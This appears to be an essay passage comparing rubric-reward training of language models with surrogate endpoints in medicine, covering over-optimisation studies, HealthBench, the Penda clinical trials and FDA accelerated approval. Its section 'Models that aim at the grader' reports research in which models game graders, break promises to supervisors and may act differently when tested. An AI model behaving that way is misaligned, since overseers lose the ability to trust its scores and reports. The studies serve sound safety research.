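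The same is true of a rubric score, which can rise for good or bad reasons. But the doctors in ACCORD had a limited set of drugs to choose from, each already tested in patients, and they could see when a patient was doing badly. Training can change billions of numbers inside a model, and the reward doesn't reflect problems the judge fails to detect.

### Choosing drugs and endpoints by the marker

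Drug companies also select by markers, though more slowly. A company may test many compounds and continue with the ones that improve the marker most, then choose the dose the same way. The molecules themselves don't change, but the set of drugs that reaches patients has been selected for its effect on the marker.

Companies can also influence which marker is accepted. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how suppressing extra heartbeats became an accepted endpoint before CAST. Even Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The FDA and the companies then organised a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could measure suppression of the extra beats instead.

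Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist, led the expert panel and set the agenda with support from several drug companies. According to Holman, most of the speakers favoured the cheaper endpoint, and Morganroth cut off critical discussion several times. The FDA accepted suppression as an endpoint, although some of its own staff acknowledged that it didn't guarantee a benefit to patients.

The companies then promoted the theory along with the drugs. They published the same studies in several journals, funded researchers who supported the theory, and paid for seminars for doctors. They also ran "seeding trials", which gave selected cardiologists experience with a drug before it went on sale. By the time CAST began, doctors had good reason to think that experts agreed on a question that was still in dispute.

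Leefmann assumes Holman's account is correct in order to make a philosophical argument, so the retelling doesn't independently confirm it. If the account is right, the companies' commercial interests affected the choice of both the drugs and the test. An AI developer has even more freedom, because it can choose the rubrics, the judge and the published benchmarks without a regulator's approval.

### The best of 1,000 answers

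Selecting by an imperfect score leads to disappointment even if nothing adapts to the score. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

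$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

Here *σ<sub>Q</sub>*² and *σ<sub>E</sub>*² are the variances of quality and error. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 2.3, which is half its score, and the other half is error. A developer who could measure quality directly would have found an answer of quality 3.24. A company that picks the best of 1,000 compounds by an equally noisy marker should expect the winner's measured effect to halve when it measures the marker again.

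With normally distributed errors, choosing from more answers still improves quality, but the result changes if very large errors are more common. Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, for example, has a similar shape near the middle but gives about one answer in 200 an error above +10.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed errors |
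|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | less than 0.01 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers typically scores about 27, almost all of it error. The developer would have done better to stop at 16 answers. Rubric scores have a maximum, which limits their errors, but if the judge is fooled into giving an empty answer full marks, that answer can still outscore nearly every honest one.

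In this calculation, extreme selection brings quality back to the average of 0 but not below it, because the errors are unrelated to quality. Training can make answers worse than they were at the start if the score overrates worse answers, as it would if longer answers scored better but contained more mistakes. Training also applies far more pressure than a single choice, because it repeats the selection hundreds of times.

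### Scores that rise while quality falls

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation date from 2022. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human opinion and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first, peaked and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When they simply chose the best of *n* answers, the large model's score *R* fitted a simple curve:

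$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, selecting the best of about 150 answers would reach the peak. The decline was milder for larger reward models and those trained on more data.

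Over-optimisation is also common in simpler systems, though it doesn't always happen. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal to reach, using rewards that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, further optimisation eventually lowered the true reward. That figure depends on the mix of worlds and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

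Their explanation is geometric. If quality improves as you walk north and the score improves as you walk north-east, then walking north-east raises both until you reach a wall that runs east-south-east. Following the wall still raises the score, but it takes you south, so quality falls. Similarly, a language model that has run out of facts to add may turn to padding, which raises its score but makes the answer worse.

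*Rubric Dropout* found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards. It trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost at least 20 times as much, so it was affordable for these checks but not for training.

On difficult HealthBench questions, the score Claude gave the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same questions rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

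If Claude were only stricter than the training judge, it would have given lower scores throughout, but its scores would not have fallen while the training judge's rose. Claude's grading errors could have changed as the answers changed, but the answers suggest a real decline. Late in training, many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every late science answer also reached the length limit, so part of the fall in science scores may have come from answers being cut off.

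The paper's remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies "well organised" then earns points for it only when that criterion is kept, while an answer that is better in many respects scores well whichever criteria remain.

| Qwen3-8B, graded by Claude | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half the criteria dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half the criteria dropped |
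|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria reduced the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the medical criteria did not change the late average. The researchers ran each condition once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

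Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropping criteria at random less effective. If two criteria both reward clear structure, dropping each with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together gave better results in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, did worse in medicine than using no remedy, with a late average of 27.0%. It may have given the most weight to the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

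### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As a model improves, the judge has to compare answers that are all fairly good, so mistakes about poor answers matter less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show how large this effect can be. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$e^{\,r/\beta}$$

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in the 2022 curve.)

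Suppose the original model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and *β* is 0.1. If the reward equals quality, training makes an answer of quality 1.0 about 150 times as likely as one of quality 0.5, and average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If the reward ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the average is still about 0.90, because the trained model rarely gives those answers. If it reverses the better half instead, the average is only about 0.60.

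Zhang and colleagues therefore refined rubrics by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. In each round, it compared the two top-scoring answers from other models and turned what distinguished them into a criterion. In one medical example, two good answers tied until the new rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them mentioned.

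They tested the rubrics on pairs of strong answers, using GPT-4.1's own preference as the reference. The initial rubrics scored the preferred answer higher in 40.3% of pairs. After four rounds of refinement, this rose to between 47.9% and 49.2%, depending on which models supplied the answers. Ties counted as wrong, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing.

Refining the rubrics had a larger effect on training. A model trained on the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons on medical answers against a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training on rubrics refined using answers from several models raised the win rate to 34.4%. The gains also lasted much longer before over-optimisation eventually set in.

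Since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, some of the gain may reflect its scoring biases. The researchers chose this design so they could compare rubrics without a change of judge affecting the results. The score on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics is better evidence of real improvement, and it rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

### Models that aim at the grader

The problems so far can arise even if a model doesn't know it is being graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study models that do know. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

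*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of how reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A coding model could write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. It predicts in its reasoning that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. A judge would find nothing wrong with the code, but the model might have cheated if it had expected the grader to miss it.

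To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. In the test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it can't finish the task without it. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results for two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

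| Promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar gap in harmless coding style choices also tended to grow during training when the grader disagreed with users or the company. When users and the company disagreed, the gap changed much less. This suggests training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

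The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a participant in an AI safety course repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The participant did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may be specific to o3's training run. Neither experiment studied a model trained mainly on rubric rewards.

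Variety in training is a plausible cause of reward-seeking. A habit such as "add a summary" earns points on some tasks, whereas working out what the grader wants can help on nearly all of them. In a mathematical toy model from *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it starts out very rare. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. If it works for large models, developers could use it to find which parts of training encourage reward-seeking and change them.

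A drug acts the same way whether or not anyone plans to measure the result. Some patients do take their tablets more reliably in the days before an appointment, which makes the marker look better than it usually is. But a reward-seeking model that can tell graded tests from ordinary use could itself behave differently in each, so a score could track real quality in every graded test and stop tracking it in ordinary use.

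### Stopping, restraining and re-scoring

An AI developer can reply that mistakes in training are much easier to correct than mistakes in drug treatment. The problem in ACCORD emerged only after years of treatment and hundreds of deaths. In *Rubric Dropout*, the second judge detected the decline during a single training run, before anyone had used the model. The developer can return to an earlier version of the model, rewrite the rubric and train again within days.

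The paper's own figures support this reply. Keeping the best version from ordinary science training would have scored 67.5%, well above the 57.4% average late in training with dropped criteria. Dropping criteria and also keeping the best version would have scored 69.8%. These peaks are the highest of about 30 measurements, so luck inflates them a little, but is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.

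Developers can also penalise the model during training for moving far from its original answers. A larger *β* does this in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, and it works somewhat like a limit on the dose of a drug, reducing both the damage from a bad reward and the benefit of a good one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping rule can avoid over-optimisation altogether in their simple worlds. To use it, a developer must know a limit on how far the reward can differ from the true goal, and nobody knows that limit for medical advice.

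In practice, developers have to rely on a second judge to decide when to stop training, and that judge may miss the same problems as the training judge. Reward-seeking is even harder to catch this way, because a model that responds to what it thinks the grader rewards may satisfy both judges. Højmark and colleagues' method can help by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes.

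The reply is strongest for errors that a better judge can see in the answer, such as padding or an unsupported claim of success. Developers have an advantage over doctors with these errors and little excuse not to use it. The advantage is much smaller when the harm appears only after someone acts on the answer. Re-scoring a year of medical answers may take an afternoon, but it doesn't show what happened to the patients.

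## Graded medical answers and what happens to patients

A few research teams have graded an AI system's medical work and also followed the people it was meant to help. For graded AI answers, these studies are the closest equivalent to the trials that tested bone density and viral load as surrogate endpoints, although physicians did most of the grading.

### HealthBench and its validation

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending where the model has to reply. The criteria for grading the replies were written by 262 physicians. Developers now use such criteria to train models as well as to test them. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed part of HealthBench into 29 general criteria, trained models on those, and tested the models on physicians' original rubrics.

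To check the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, where 1 is perfect. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among the physicians.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians who graded the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians passed 77% of what they graded, and two people who each passed 77% of replies at random would disagree 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians therefore disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by guessing.

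Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained 4 to 7% of the variation, and medical specialty explained almost none. When a conversation was ambiguous or left out facts a doctor would want, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could fix such conversations, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement seems to depend on how a particular physician reads a particular reply.

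Newer judges have not obviously done better. In the October test by Han and Kim, five judges together reached a macro-F1 of 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading instructions and about 0.68 with the plain criteria. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.709, because the sample was different and the judges ran at low reasoning settings. Physicians also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them.

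All of this concerns whether scores are valid for single outputs, not whether higher scores go with healthier patients. Most work in the field has the same limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes validation as a comparison with experts. Where researchers made that comparison, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks.

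### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review an officer's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a warning the officer must read before continuing. The officer still decides what to do.

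Two studies tested the tool. In the first, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

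The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patient outcomes as its main measure. With funding from the Gates Foundation, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and telephoned their patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six family physicians graded 2,000 of the visits and decided which patients had had a treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care.

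| | First study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,347 patients analysed |
| Graded diagnosis | 16% fewer errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Graded treatment | 13% fewer errors (7% to 18%) | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patient outcome, with and without the tool | Not feeling better after 8 days: 3.8% and 4.3% (p = 0.23) | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% and 2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

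Both studies found better grades but no clear difference in how patients fared. These results don't rule out an effect on patients. In the first study, the share of patients who didn't feel better was 12% lower with the tool, with a rough confidence interval from 24% lower to 3% higher. The benefit to patients could therefore have been as large as the 13% fall in treatment errors, or zero. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data, which makes the result even less certain.

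In the trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failure rates differ between clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects those differences. After adjustment, the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

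On average, the adjusted result is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but an effect that large now looks unlikely. Under the same assumptions, reliably detecting a 23% reduction would take nearly 40,000 patients, about four times as many as they enrolled.

### Why better grades may change little

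One possible reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within days whether or not a reviewer would approve of the prescription. In the first study, the tool prevented a treatment error in about 1 of every 14 visits, a 13% reduction, so the physicians must have found treatment errors in roughly 57% of the visits without it. Yet only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered the call said they didn't feel better. A tool that corrects hundreds of such errors may therefore prevent only a few bad outcomes in the following two weeks.

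Some errors don't harm patients until later. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer at Penda credited the tool with helping her catch a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If the officer had sent the child home, a 14-day follow-up might well have recorded nothing wrong.

Advice also has to change what the clinician does. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about the advice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

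The trial found no clear change in the treatments it checked most closely. The odds of correct antibiotic use were 0.86 times as high with the tool (0.48 to 1.55), which is consistent with either a useful improvement or a real deterioration. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

The patient outcomes have weaknesses too. The trial could count inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses as treatment failures, so its main outcome was itself partly a grade. In the first study, 7.9% of patients with prescriptions that physicians rated inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients with only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Rewarding a model for keeping patients from going elsewhere could therefore encourage unnecessary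 antibiotics.

Deaths and hospital admissions are much harder to misread, but they were rare. The trial recorded them in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and the interval for the odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94. Detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

### What the graders could see

In both studies, the physicians graded what clinicians had written down. By the end of the first study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. History-taking errors fell by 32%, more than any other kind, and they are the easiest kind to fix by writing more. Some of the improvement in grades therefore probably came from better notes rather than better care.

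Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the visits, using the same instructions as the physicians:

| Reduction in errors with the tool | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Investigations (tests ordered) | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

Each model agreed with the physicians more closely than the physicians agreed with one another, which by the usual standard made the models excellent judges. But GPT-4.1's estimate of the benefit to treatment was about 70% larger than the physicians', so a developer who relied on the models would have expected much more from the tool.

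Korom and colleagues offer a possible reason in Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians with the tool had been revising their notes after a model flagged problems, and similar models then graded those notes. Penda had also made unresolved red warnings a target by telling each clinician how often their visits ended with one and how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% among those who could not see the warnings.

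The first explanation is more likely for at least part of the gap, though the models may also have graded more consistently than the physicians and come closer to the truth. The physicians agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, and random grading mistakes shrink a measured effect. But the physicians were about equally inconsistent in all four categories, so more consistent grading should have enlarged every estimate, and the estimates for tests and diagnosis barely changed.

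### When the patient has to use the answer

Patients who consult a chatbot have no clinical officer to filter its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested how well people do with chatbots on their own, using 1,298 participants in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, then named possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

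| Stage | Relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model mentions it while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant names it in the final answer | less than 34.5% |

Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had (1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as people without them. With 600 answers in each group, a comparison between two groups is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that these chatbots didn't greatly improve people's choices, whereas the Penda results don't rule out a substantial benefit.

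Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. The models listed an average of 2.2 possible conditions, of which about a third were right, and participants were little better than chance at picking the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice from a model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

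Scores on exam questions didn't predict these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. The order of the models also changed. Command R+ identified the fewest conditions when it read the scenarios itself but mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, although chance could explain that lead.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. People did no better on the scenarios where the simulated patients did well. Training a medical chatbot through conversations with simulated patients, with rewards based on a rubric, may therefore optimise it for users who don't behave like real ones.

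HealthBench avoids part of this problem because it includes criteria for asking about missing information. But its conversations are written in advance, so the score can't depend on whether the user understands the reply or answers the model's question. Current models are also far more capable than the three that Bean and colleagues tested in 2024, and may be better at drawing out symptoms. The participants in that study weren't ill, so it didn't measure health outcomes. Choosing the right course of action is itself a surrogate for a patient's outcome, though a closer one than the quality of the chatbot's answer.

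### A chain of surrogates in breast screening

The largest trial of medical AI with results close to a patient outcome tested a system that reads mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Developers did not train this system on rubric scores, so the trial is not direct evidence about rubrics, but it does show that many steps can separate a good measurement from a patient outcome.

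After detection, the next outcome is interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The final outcome is deaths from breast cancer, and those results will take years.

The published percentages show that the first two steps are only weakly related. Suppose the women screened without AI had 100 cancers, with about 74 found at screening and 26 appearing before the next screening (interval cancers). An equally large group screened with AI would have 12% fewer interval cancers, or 23. Since screening with AI found 80.5% of that group's cancers, it would have found about 95. Radiologists with AI would therefore have found 21 more cancers at screening, but there would have been only 3 fewer interval cancers.

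Some of the other 18 may be dangerous tumours that would have surfaced after the next screening, and finding them early could save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating those only does harm. Both kinds raise the detection rate. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence because it means screening caught tumours that would soon have caused symptoms, but even that doesn't guarantee that earlier treatment changes who survives.

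### Counting the comparisons

Trials that could link grades to patient outcomes are rare. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine published up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the Penda trial as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes rather than clinicians' performance.

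Research on clinicians who work with language models has the same gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled such studies and found that documentation quality improved, but 26 to 36% of the documentation still contained factual errors. They call for larger trials in ordinary clinics that prioritize safety and errors.

A trial-level estimate requires measuring each system change's effect on both the grade and patients. AI Consult has both measurements, but its two studies tested nearly the same tool in the same chain of clinics, so they count as one change. The Oxford-led study by Bean and colleagues compared three models but had no patients. The mammography system belongs to a different class. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials published in 2026, which tested a chatbot that helps patients move from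 primary care to a specialist and a chatbot for primary care. Even if both trials have a usable grade and a health outcome, there would be only three system changes to compare.

Three changes are far too few to estimate the relation. A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so R² is 1 whatever the true relation, and a third point adds very little. The AI trials also compare having a tool with not having one, whereas a developer who trains on rubrics needs to know whether a newly trained model is better for patients than the last. None of these studies compared patients' results using a model before and after rubric training.

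Filling the gap with trials like Penda's would be slow. Updating a working tool probably affects patients less than introducing it. A trial would need more than 160,000 patients to detect the effect of a new version that prevented about 11% of treatment failures, half the reduction estimated for AI Consult. Twenty such trials, roughly the number in a typical medical meta-analysis of a surrogate, would need over three million patients, and Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. Researchers could use fewer patients by measuring a more common outcome, such as whether blood pressure is under control after six months, but that outcome would also be a surrogate endpoint.

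## Checking outcomes after approval or release

A regulator can approve a drug because it improves a surrogate endpoint and still require a later check on whether it helps patients. The FDA has done this since 1992 through its accelerated approval programme. AI developers also have to decide what to check after they release a model because it scored well.

### How accelerated approval works

According to the FDA's *Project Confirm* web page, the agency created the programme in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. It covers drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. A company first shows that its drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA also considers how severe and rare the disease is, and whether other treatments are available. The evidence that the drug changes the surrogate must meet the usual standard, and the agency accepts more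 uncertainty only about whether that change will help patients.

The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, with dates agreed in advance. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If the trial fails or falls far behind schedule, the agency can ask the company to withdraw the drug and start formal proceedings if it refuses. Each approval covers one use of a drug, called an indication, so a drug can lose its approval for one cancer and stay on sale for another.

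Confirmatory trials are usually much larger than the pivotal trials used for approval. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* reports a median of 520 patients in confirmatory trials and 164 in pivotal trials for indications approved from 2009 to 2018. Patients who take a drug early therefore accept more uncertainty about both its benefit and its rare side effects.

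### Thirty years of results

In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022) at the drug company Amgen counted 278 accelerated approvals and recorded the status of each at the end of 2021.

| Year of approval | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 |
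| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 |
| Total | 278 | 139 (50%) | 32 (12%) | 107 (38%) |

Conversion took a median of 3.2 years. Most of the open cases were more recent than that, but 30 were older. Beakes-Read and colleagues count 22 of the 30 as on time, but 12 of those were on time only because the company and the FDA had revised the dates. Federal inspectors used the original dates and found in 2022 that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials were late. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites that figure in an assessment for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US body that evaluates the value of medicines.

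Withdrawals used to take far longer than conversions. The median time to withdrawal was about ten years for drugs approved before 2012 and 3.5 years for those approved later. Part of this drop arises because the data end in 2021, when a drug approved in 2015 could not yet have spent ten years on the market. Slower withdrawals of the newer drugs will raise the 3.5-year median. Friends of Cancer Research's more recent *30 years of accelerated approval* counts 189 conversions among 344 approvals through 2024, so the share converted has changed little.

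The FDA can convert a drug's accelerated approval to regular approval without anyone having checked the patient outcome. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 48 cancer indications that the FDA had converted. Nineteen conversions relied on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival and 7 on tumour shrinkage, and one followed a trial with a negative result. Of 46 indications approved for more than five years, the FDA had converted 29, but the drug had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial for only 20.

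The pattern is similar outside cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports on 19 conversions to full approval between 2013 and 2024, of which 10 relied on surrogates. Seven of the 19 used the same endpoint as the original approval. Repeating a surrogate measurement can show that the first result wasn't luck, but not whether the surrogate predicts the outcome. The repeat is a reasonable basis for conversion only if researchers have validated the surrogate in the meantime, as the FDA concluded they had for viral load.

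A failed trial doesn't reliably end an approval either. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) covers 57 indications approved from 1992 to 2018. Nine confirmatory trials failed to verify a benefit, but only one indication left the market because of a failed trial, and that took more than eleven years.

### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

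Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, blocks a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. The FDA first approved it for colorectal cancer in 2004. In the E2100 trial, women with advanced breast cancer who took bevacizumab with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel went a median of 5.5 months longer before their cancer progressed than women on paclitaxel alone, but they did not live significantly longer.

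The FDA's advisers voted five to four against approval in December 2007. The agency granted accelerated approval anyway in February 2008, and Genentech agreed to supply results from two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1. Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, set out the results side by side:

| Trial and chemotherapy | Extra months without progression (median) | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
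|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.43) |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 2.9 | 0.69 | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.13) |

The confirmatory trials showed statistically significant gains in progression-free survival, but the gains were much smaller than in E2100, especially when measured in months. Kaltenboeck and colleagues incorrectly write that these trials showed no such benefit.

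Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, gave a likely reason in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (2010). The investigators had stopped E2100 early, after 357 of the 546 planned events, because the results looked good. A trial stopped at a favourable moment tends to overstate the benefit, for the same reason that the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Others suggested that bevacizumab worked unusually well with paclitaxel. A later trial, MERiDiAN, tested that combination again. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* gives the median time without progression as 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 months without it, a gain of only 2.2 months.

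Side effects also weighed against the drug. Across the three trials, 37% of women on bevacizumab had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone. Genentech had no evidence that the drug relieved symptoms or improved quality of life.

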